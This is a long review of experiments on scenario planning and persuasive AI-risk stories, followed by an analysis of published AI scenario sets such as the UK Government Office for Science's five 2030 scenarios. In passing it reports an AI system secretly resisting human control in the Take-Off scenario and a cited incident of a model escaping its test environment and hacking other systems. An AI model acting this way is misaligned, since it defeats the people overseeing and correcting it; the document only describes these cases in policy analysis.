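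In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) studied the habit of sticking with a strategy after it has stopped working. Participants played a business game with several rounds and had to change strategy to succeed. Those who analysed multiple scenarios adapted better. According to the paper, imagining different futures helped indirectly, by strengthening players' belief in a new strategy, which then led them to switch. The effect also depended on how well players had done before.

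In a game that rewards changing strategy, any technique that encourages change will help players. The same technique might have cost them money if the old strategy had remained the best one. People in AI policy disagree about whether the old strategy is still the best one. Some think existing product safety and liability laws are adequate for AI, while others think those laws no longer work.

Scenario training helped forecasters less than probability training in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to one of these courses, each about 45 minutes long, or to no training. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against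 giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, the error Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). Over the first year, scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. Among people working alone, average scores for forecasts made in a question's first week were 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. In the second year's experiment, the researchers kept only the probability course.

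This is a fair comparison of two short courses, but a poor guide to whether a committee should read scenarios. The forecasters learned to invent possibilities, whereas a committee would read a finished set. Their questions stayed open for about three months on average, so past frequencies were often useful for forecasting, but there is no record of how often an AI treaty holds for ten years. The tournament also didn't measure whether better forecasts led anyone to choose a better policy.

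### Written and computed scenarios

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested what users thought of scenarios produced by scenario discovery, which searches for the conditions under which a policy fails. In two experiments, users preferred the simpler and more accurate descriptions produced by combining several inputs, but mainly when those inputs were similar in meaning. For example, an analyst could reasonably combine the supply of AI chips and of electricity for data centres, because together they determine how much computing power is available. Combining chip supply with public trust in government might fit the simulation just as well, but the result would be hard to name.

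Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts, who found written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. The experts thought computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for understanding trade-offs and choosing between them. A committee could use written scenarios in its first hearing to agree on what to study, and computed ones later to compare versions of a licensing law. Only users' opinions support this sequence, though, and the students' praise for harmful scenarios is a reason to test it against actual choices.

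### Contrast and caution

The fishery and transport studies both suggest that using several scenarios leads people to prefer plans that can cope with different futures. Which policy seems cautious depends on the dangers in the set, so this preference isn't a general push towards caution. Suppose an AI scenario set includes a serious accident with an unlicensed model, but no story in which a backlog of licence applications delays a valuable medicine. Readers who concentrate on the worst case will favour strict licensing. If the set includes the delayed medicine but not the accident, readers who concentrate on the worst case will oppose strict licensing. A set with both gives readers a reason to look for a third policy, such as licensing with a deadline for decisions.

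People sometimes neglect the worst case. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people predicting when they would finish a task focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. People may find it easier to imagine failure for a fishery than for their own plans. If so, AI developers might take the worst cases in a set less seriously than outside regulators would.

None of these studies compared a high-contrast set with a low-contrast one and then scored the decisions. The comparison of mild and strong scenarios about phones comes closest, and the stronger versions made no significant difference. But both versions described the same events, so the researchers varied only the force of the language, not the factors on which the scenarios differed. Their result suggests that writers gain little by replacing "a serious accident" with "a devastating accident", but it doesn't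 show whether adding a scenario with an AI treaty to a set that has none would lead to better decisions.

Putting opposite scenarios side by side has a known drawback. In the contrast experiments by Goodwin and colleagues, seeing the opposite scenario led people to make more extreme forecasts and to be more confident in them. A group that compares an AI utopia with an AI catastrophe may therefore become surer of what each would involve without learning anything new about either.

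Teams can get a wider range of futures by changing one word in their instructions. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) gave 264 online participants diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19. They asked the participants for high and low future values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". With the simpler house-price diagram, the average gap between the high and low values was about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". With the more complex diagram, the gap was almost the same for "probable" and "plausible", but more than twice as wide for "surprising".

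Most planners ask for extreme but plausible outcomes, so they may get futures little more extreme than people already expect. Asking for surprising outcomes would increase contrast. Derbyshire and colleagues did not test whether wider ranges were more accurate or led to better decisions. A committee that received only surprising scenarios might also reasonably object that none of them covered ordinary years.

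### Closer to a political dispute

In most of these experiments, students or managers worked towards goals that somebody else had set. In the fishery, a participant could choose an acceptable balance between the catch and the health of the stock. Boat owners and conservationists would disagree about what was acceptable, and a strategy that scored 65 in every future for one side might score 20 for the other. The transport experts represented different organisations, but they all wanted freight to move, and none of them was accountable for the recommendations.

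Actual policymakers may also be harder to influence. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes an experiment with 217 participants at the 2015 climate conference in Paris, more than half of them negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Participants estimated how likely various temperature increases by 2100 were, then saw projections from climate models. The policymakers gave the projections less weight than their own earlier beliefs, but they revised their estimates more when they saw individual models' estimates as well as a statistical range. This gives some support to showing policymakers several distinct possibilities instead of one summary, although temperature estimates are not scenarios and the experiment measured beliefs rather than votes.

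In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) tested how climate scenarios affect support for real policies. In April 2024, they showed 3,019 people in Spain one of six scenarios, with warming by 2100 ranging from 1.5 to 4 degrees and extreme weather events increasing by 15 to 200 percent. They asked whether the state should fund policies such as renewable energy plants and subsidies for electric cars, and whether people would accept higher taxes to pay for them. The more severe scenarios did not significantly increase support for state funding or for higher taxes, and people on the left and right responded alike.

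A second survey of 3,997 people in 2025 kept the warming at 2.5 degrees and varied which disasters the text mentioned. Mentioning torrential rain, floods or heatwaves had no significant effect, and mentioning wildfires or droughts had inconsistent effects. Each person read only one scenario, so the surveys measured the effect of its severity or content and did not test whether comparing several would help. Rodon and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenarios were abstract and that 2100 may have seemed too distant. The transport experts, who changed most of their judgements after a single scenario, had spent a morning discussing it, while the Spanish respondents saw a graph and a short text, so time and discussion may matter more than how alarming a scenario is.

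Some researchers doubt that experiments suit scenario planning. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* defends their use, partly by distinguishing direct replications, which repeat a study as closely as possible, from conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a different way. AI policy needs conceptual replications, because repeating the fishery experiment with more participants would make the original result more certain but would not show whether scenarios help people who want different things.

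*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) offers a design that researchers could adapt. Participants read a neutral introduction to a controversial American policy and stated their views. Each then watched an unrelated video, completed a written reflection exercise, or talked to an AI system that guided their reflection. Afterwards, they discussed the policy online in groups of three, each with at least one supporter and one opponent, and answered a final survey.

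To test scenario sets, researchers could replace the reflection exercises by giving each group a set of four scenarios, a forecast, or a forecast with a detailed worst case. Comparing the first and last conditions would show whether scenarios do more than draw attention to danger. Each group could then try to agree on an AI licensing law, and each member could separately rate how acceptable the result would be in several futures that nobody had seen beforehand. The futures need to be new because a group can always write a law that suits the four scenarios it was given.

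## Whether vivid stories about AI change policy views

Campaigners who publish a story about AI usually want its readers to support a policy. Researchers have tested such stories by measuring whether a future feels closer to the reader's own life, whether it seems more likely, and whether the reader supports a law that addresses it. One of these can change without the others. A nurse might read about an AI system that misallocates hospital beds, picture it happening on her own ward, and think it more likely than before. She might still oppose an AI licensing law because she distrusts the agency that would issue the licences.

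### Feeling closer to a future

Stories most reliably make a possible future feel closer, especially when people help write them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future in *The As-If Machine*. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The program then writes an opening in which an event begins to affect them, and as they continue the story, it suggests short continuations they can accept or ignore.

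One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding. The main group used the program to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The other experiment, with 894 people, used a story about a cyberattack on satellites. In both experiments, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, and a second used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

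Writing a personal story made people feel closer to the issue than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the effects were 0.80 and 0.90. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the issue than about 64 percent of those who read one.

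The experiments do not show which part of the program was responsible, since its users got a personal story, a writing task and an AI assistant together. The assistant's text was probably not the main cause, because people who accepted more of it did not feel closer to the issue. In the science funding experiment, the expert's story ended happily, with a new treatment curing a girl's cancer, so some of the difference could come from comparing a story about loss with one about success.

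In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned American parents to read a factual report about the climate in 2050, a letter from a stranger living then, or a letter that seemed to come from their own child. A language model wrote the letters, using the child's name, age and location in the last version. Participants only read, and each read about two futures, one with strong climate policy and one without.

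Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050, the stranger's by 0.63 points and the child's by 0.54. But parents who read a letter were about as likely as those who read the report to say that climate change would mostly affect people they did not know. Using the child's name had no measurable additional effect.

The analysis covers the 1,654 parents who opened both futures. Of these, 659 read the report, but only 515 and 480 read the two kinds of letter. The researchers had planned equal groups, so parents who got letters were probably more likely to skip one. Those who read both letters may have been unusually patient or interested, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

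### Believing it likelier

Even short texts can make an AI catastrophe seem more possible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about its present harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read none.

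The survival headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first, however, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone can think AI could kill millions and still doubt that it will, so Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately in the third.

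The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and job losses. In one experiment, headlines about the threat to human survival seemed to make people think present harms would matter less, but the result did not recur in the next. People worried more about present harms than about extinction whichever headlines they read. A writer who adds a catastrophe to a scenario set therefore has little reason to fear, at least in the short term, that readers will stop caring about the scenario on jobs.

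Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans packets of articles about AI. Four packets were neutral explanations that differed in the technology they described and in whether the wording made AI sound human. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people who read it had a worse view of AI's effect on society afterward and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether it made them more worried that humans might lose control of AI, the fear one would most expect such a packet to increase.

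Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, but didn't compare them with the other groups' answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing each time, which could explain part of the change in those answers. The result about society is more reliable. The human-sounding wording made little difference, like the stronger adjectives in the experiment with scenarios about phones.

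Less confidence in testing could also reduce support for some safety policies. A reader who decides that nobody can test AI properly may become more supportive of a ban but less supportive of a licensing law that depends on tests. Hou and colleagues did not ask about either policy.

Live discussion can also change people's views, though the evidence is weaker. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on the danger of superhuman AI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

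The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The event had no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend. The audience was also unusual, since AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

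Vivid detail can also make a future seem less likely. On a seven-point scale, the stranger's climate letter reduced the perceived likelihood of the good future by 0.42 points, and the child's letter reduced it by 0.30. Neither letter significantly changed the perceived likelihood of the bad future. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the result is still a useful counterexample to Tetlock's exercise, in which imagining futures in detail made them all seem more likely.

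One possible explanation is that details help readers picture a story but also give them something to doubt. In the science-funding experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for finding the story effective and for finding it ineffective. An AI story in which a laboratory loses control of a model "on 14 March 2029" could have the same problem.

### Supporting a policy

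Stories affect support for policies much less predictably than they affect closeness. In experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, writing a personal story increased closeness almost equally for both topics, but its effect on policy attitudes was very different for each.

| Subject | Comparison group | Closeness (SD) | Policy attitudes (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
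| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Read an expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite security | Wrote about something unrelated | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about science funding than about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the program improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Among the rest, the program had almost no effect.

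The experiments also used different questions. The science funding experiment had only two, and one was about how much American science had benefited the participant, which isn't really a question about policy. The satellite experiment had seven, including whether people would vote against a candidate who cut the budget. Ashkinaze and colleagues found little sign that other differences between the experiments explained the gap, but they did not vary how firm people's opinions were, so their explanation remains a good guess.

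If they are right, a story should change views of an unfamiliar proposal, such as inspections of large AI training runs, more than views of a familiar one, such as help for workers who lose their jobs. Stories should also have less effect each year as people hear more about AI and make up their minds.

The climate letters did not detectably change support for a package of climate policies. Compared with the factual report, support on a seven-point scale was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letter and 0.05 points lower after the child's, and the margins of error rule out an increase of more than about 0.2 points. The researchers also offered each parent a 50-cent bonus, which the parent could donate to a tree-planting charity. Parents who read a letter were three to four percentage points more likely to donate, but this difference could be due to chance.

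Telling people that powerful AI will arrive sooner does not seem to increase support either. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises a survey of 2,440 American adults that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang conducted in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group saw no date. Taken together, the three versions increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

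UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 version significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggest that a distant date may have seemed more believable than a near one. People who have since watched AI take over much of the programming at leading laboratories might find early dates easier to believe. Even so, the result is another reason not to rely on dates alone to create contrast between scenarios.

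Later experiments have found that messages about AI can change policy views. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies for adopting AI.

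The largest experiment covered jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the control group of 3,304 people, who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about the subject. The table shows how many percentage points each statement moved those figures.

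| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement therefore increased demand for action without making people more ready to act. Its effects on particular policies were also hard to interpret, because all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. The clearest difference was in support for a robot tax, which was higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

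Each statement also ended by promising matching policies, such as protection for workers, so readers may have been responding to the promise as much as to the description of the future. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. More evidence may come from *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered in June 2026. They planned to recruit 1,500 participants and use videos about technology replacing workers or making them more productive, and had posted no results at the time of registration.

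### Absorption, distance and framing

According to one theory, stories persuade because readers become absorbed in them and stop arguing with the message. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by combining their two experiments and estimating how the program changed attitudes, compared with the expert's story. Closeness alone accounted for 0.15 standard deviations of the effect, closeness making people more absorbed accounted for another 0.05, and absorption alone accounted for almost nothing.

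This counts against absorption as the main explanation, but not decisively. The researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time, after the task, so people who already supported satellite security may have said the subject felt close to them. The calculation also assumes that closeness leads to absorption and not the reverse.

According to one theory of psychological distance, people think about remote events in abstract terms, so making an event feel closer in time, place or personal relevance should make them more willing to act. Closeness was associated with support in the satellite experiment. But the science-funding experiment produced the same increase in closeness with little change in attitudes, and in Menon and Zhang's survey, moving the arrival of AI from 2060 to 2026 did not increase support for any policy.

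People can feel close to a problem without knowing which policy would solve it. An accountant who vividly imagines losing her job to AI may decide to retrain or save more without forming any opinion about a universal basic income. In the science-funding experiment, about 13 percent of participants' substantive criticisms were that they had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a public issue. A writer who wants a personal AI story to affect views about a law needs to show how that law, or its absence, led to the character's trouble.

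Framing is a simpler explanation. A message draws attention to some features of an issue, and people then give those features more weight. This fits the results of Battiston and colleagues, whose statements had no characters and almost no plot. The pessimistic statement had its largest effect on how many people mentioned job losses, and a smaller effect on how many wanted intervention. Framing also explains why the effects faded, since people can later stop thinking about a reason that a text brought to mind.

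Menon and Zhang most likely found no effect on policy views because they asked about particular measures. Framing does not immediately explain their result, since their texts also presented AI as a threat to jobs. Battiston and colleagues got their clearest results when they asked whether politicians should intervene at all, and less consistent ones when they asked about specific policies. A frightening account of AI may persuade people that something should be done, while their views about taxes and welfare still determine what they want done. The Spanish climate surveys, which also asked about specific policies, fit this pattern.

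### What campaigners' own tests add

Campaigners have run their own tests, which are weaker evidence because the people running them want to find a message that works. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This ranking depends partly on how well written each message was. It also measures immediate appeal, which may be a poor guide to support for a law a month later.

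Trippenbach and colleagues draw on general psychological research to argue that stories such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, and that reminders of death make readers defensive. The experiments with headlines and the Doomsday packet don't fit these claims well, because readers of alarming material changed some of their views in the expected direction. But the researchers who ran those experiments measured beliefs about AI, and people who accept a warning may still not join a campaign.

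Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 whose participants used dials to record their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. The next replaced them with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. The firm says this made catastrophic risks seem plausible. That is a sensible hypothesis for story writers, but the firm also changed other parts of the script and reports no control group. In the first round, participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the campaign may not have needed to frighten them.

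### One story or a contrasting set

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read either one AI story or a contrasting set and compared their policy views. The climate letter study has a similar design, but everyone in it, including the control group, read about two futures. Powdthavee and colleagues suspect that presenting both futures together may have made the good one seem less achievable, and they suggest testing letters that describe only one.

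The balanced statement in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues is the best available substitute. It told readers that the future was uncertain and combined the hopes and fears from the other two statements. If the hopes and fears had equal influence, it should have raised demand for intervention by about 2 points, halfway between the effects of the other two statements. It raised demand by 4 points, closer to the effect of the pessimistic statement, although the difference between 2 and 4 could be due to chance. It also shifted readers' willingness to sign petitions away from the optimistic one. A scenario set that gives equal space to good and bad futures may therefore move readers towards regulation.

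Informal polls by the research group AI Impacts point the other way. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read an argument that AI is dangerous, and estimated it again. When the page listed counterarguments under the argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change. In the main poll of 500 people, which included no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them.

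These polls are weak evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, and many answers made little sense. For example, participants rated a deliberately irrelevant argument, that AI might contribute to music production, as one of the three most compelling. Counterarguments also differ from scenarios because they give people a reason to reject the danger, while a second scenario describes another possibility without refuting the first.

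This evidence suggests that a contrasting set will push readers less strongly in one direction than a single alarming story, but will still shift their views. Confirming this would take a large study. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention by 2.7 points more than the balanced one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between a story and a set, researchers would need about 4,600 people in each group, compared with about 2,700 in each statement group in the three-country experiment. They would need still more to measure whether the difference lasted, because many participants would not return for a second survey.

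## What published AI scenario sets look like

Governments, institutes and companies published several exploratory AI scenario sets in 2025 and 2026, and some explain in detail how the writers chose their scenarios. Comparing the documents shows which futures the writers included and left out, but not what readers remember, believe or decide afterwards.

The table covers five sets. Two come from government foresight teams: the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*. A European think tank wrote Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. For the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, described how far AI's abilities might advance. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, covered the American economy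 in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| Publisher or authors | Date | Scenarios | Main uncertainties | Horizon | Names | Likelihoods given? | Policy responses assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 5 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | 2030 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off | No | None by the UK |
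| Centre for Future Generations | Evidence to April 2025 | 5, with two endings each | Speed of progress, concentration of developers | About 2029 to 2032 | Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off | No | Yes, inside the stories |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Undated | 4 | Themes instead of axes | About 2035 | AI everywhere all at once, Wired for connection, Algorithms in the shadows, Automation's ripples and riptides | No | Incidental, such as a lawsuit |
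| Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | 4, with eight variants | Progress in capability | 2030 | Progress Stalls, Slows, Continues, Accelerates | No | Only as one influence on progress |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 3 | Capability, speed of adoption, effect on workers | 2030 | Modest, substantial, extreme | No | No pause or block on data centres |

### From 32 combinations to five

The British analysts wrote their first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025 in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. With help from more than 70 experts, they settled on five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. They gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They used morphological analysis to test each outcome against every other and discarded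 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 and chose the five they considered most diverse and informative.

Starting with five uncertainties, rather than two, kept questions such as safety and geopolitics from becoming afterthoughts, but it meant giving up the simple map that two axes provide.

The consistency test made the set easier to defend, because it was harder for critics to dismiss a scenario as self-contradictory. But the test depended on what seemed coherent in 2023, and it missed a problem in one of the five scenarios. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combined widespread job losses with a score of 3 out of 5 for AI adoption. In 2026 the analysts raised the score to 5, because so many jobs could disappear only if many firms used AI.

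The vote drew on knowledge that no formula contains, and experts who help choose a set may be more willing to use it. However, contrast depends on which scenarios are chosen together, and 13 scenarios can form 1,287 different sets of five. If people vote for scenarios one at a time, two similar ones can both win.

Two of the winning scenarios seem to have been more alike than their scores suggested. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 1 on safety and "AI on a Knife Edge" scored 4, but both were partly about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In 2026 the analysts merged the two because they overlapped.

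### The 2026 revision

For the new version, the analysts made job displacement a separate uncertainty. It had been part of adoption, which mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. With six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, there were now 15,625 possible combinations. The analysts worked from the old scenarios instead of selecting again from these combinations. They rewrote four and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more opportunities.

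In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and AI changes the economy less than people expected. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best ones, and criminals and hostile states exploit them. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote employee does, yet people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI replaces large numbers of office workers, and two American companies dominate the market. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

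The analysts printed these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means many companies and countries compete and open models match closed ones. A high score for security means AI stays under control and misuse is limited. The sum of the gaps between two scenarios' scores on all six uncertainties roughly measures how much they differ, from 0 to 24.

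| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

The average gap is 11.6. The largest average gap any five scenarios could have on these scales is 14.4, because at most six of the ten pairs can be at opposite ends of any one scale. The set therefore has about 80 percent of the maximum possible contrast, which is a lot for scenarios that also have to be believable.

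Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ least. Their accounts of the job market are almost identical in places. In both, most firms automate many of the roles that people can do remotely, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. A trade unionist might find the two scenarios much the same, although the economy grows rapidly in one and hardly benefits from AI in the other. Someone worried about losing control of AI would find them very different, because they score 4 and 1 on security, and a simple sum cannot settle which reader is right.

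The ranking also depends on which uncertainties are listed. If job displacement were left out, Transformation Economy and Take-Off would differ by 7 points, and so would Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Small changes in the scores matter less. An annex to the report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3, but Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair with either score.

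### Three speeds of progress

The five scenarios fall into three groups by speed of AI progress. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. This grouping makes the set easier to remember, since readers can learn three groups before they learn five stories. It also shows that the speed of progress does not determine everything else. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second.

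The pairs are less useful for explaining why, because the two scenarios in each pair differ on all five of the other uncertainties.

Take-Off, the only scenario with very rapid progress, also has misaligned AI, an arms race and mass unemployment, so readers cannot see what rapid progress would look like if AI remained under control. Many people who work on AI hope for that future, and others think it impossible. The set leaves out this dispute and may lead readers to assume that rapid progress must end badly.

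Readers can also infer a forecast from the grouping that the analysts did not intend. When the analysts turned the 2023 scenario "AI Wild West" into Open Frontier, they lowered its capability score from 3 to 1, which moved it from continued progress to a slowdown. In the weighted-average model of how readers judge likelihood, if the set has a weight of 0.3, changing one of five scenarios to a slowdown raises a reader's estimate of a slowdown by six percentage points.

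### No likelihoods and no British policy

The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely each scenario was, so officials who disagree about timelines can use the same document. But it gives them no guidance on how to divide money between preparing for Slow Burn and preparing for Take-Off.

Adding probabilities later would be difficult because, according to the analysts, the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so experts could not sensibly divide 100 percent among them the way forecasters can when scenarios have clear boundaries.

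The report does contain forecasts, however, and readers can find the publisher's real opinion in them. One of its main findings is that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate the development of the most advanced AI. That makes Open Frontier, where many companies and nations compete, look less likely than the other scenarios. Similarly, the Centre for Future Generations gives no likelihoods for its scenarios but says that futures without disruption are unlikely.

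The British scenarios also assume that the UK government does not intervene, which makes them useful for testing policies. If Transformation Economy already included a retraining programme, officials could not use it to compare the country's prospects with and without one. The assumption also keeps the analysts from appearing to endorse a policy.

The drawback is that some of the futures are hard to believe, because no British government would watch unemployment rise to recession levels and do nothing. The scenarios may therefore seem bleaker than any future the country would reach, and the analysts say that intervention could produce better ones. Foreign governments, however, are free to act. In Take-Off, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector.

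The rule is also hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so this scenario seems to require a British policy after all. Officials who use it to test whether Britain should join such an agreement would be assuming the answer.

### What one department did with the set

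The analysts report that government departments have used the scenarios widely. This shows there is demand for them, but doesn't show whether they improved policy. The report's most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its plans for the health and care system.

The department decided that advanced AI was coming and that the question was how the health system would use it, so it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. It then extended the three scenarios further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them.

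This saved time and produced scenarios that health officials could recognise. But it removed the futures in which a hospital signs a long contract for AI that never becomes reliable enough to do the job. The gaps between the three remaining scenarios add up to 32 points. Replacing Transformation Economy with Slow Burn would have raised the total to 40, the highest for any three of the five, and let the department test whether its plans depend on rapid progress. Users who keep only some of a publisher's scenarios can easily lose the contrast that the full set was designed to provide.

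### Twenty-five parameters and two axes

The Centre for Future Generations started with more uncertainties than the British analysts but produced a simpler map. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and were neither remote causes nor consequences of the rest. The team turned each into a yes/no question, giving 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the others into about ten storylines.

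The published version presents five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. These two axes allow only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share one. The axes help readers navigate the set, which the team built from many more factors.

The definitions are more precise than the British scores. Automated AI research, for example, means that AI could speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A treaty counts only if it is binding and at least 20 countries or regions join, including the United States, the European Union and China. People who disagree about the future can still agree on whether one of these definitions has been met, which is much harder with a score like "Cooperation: 3".

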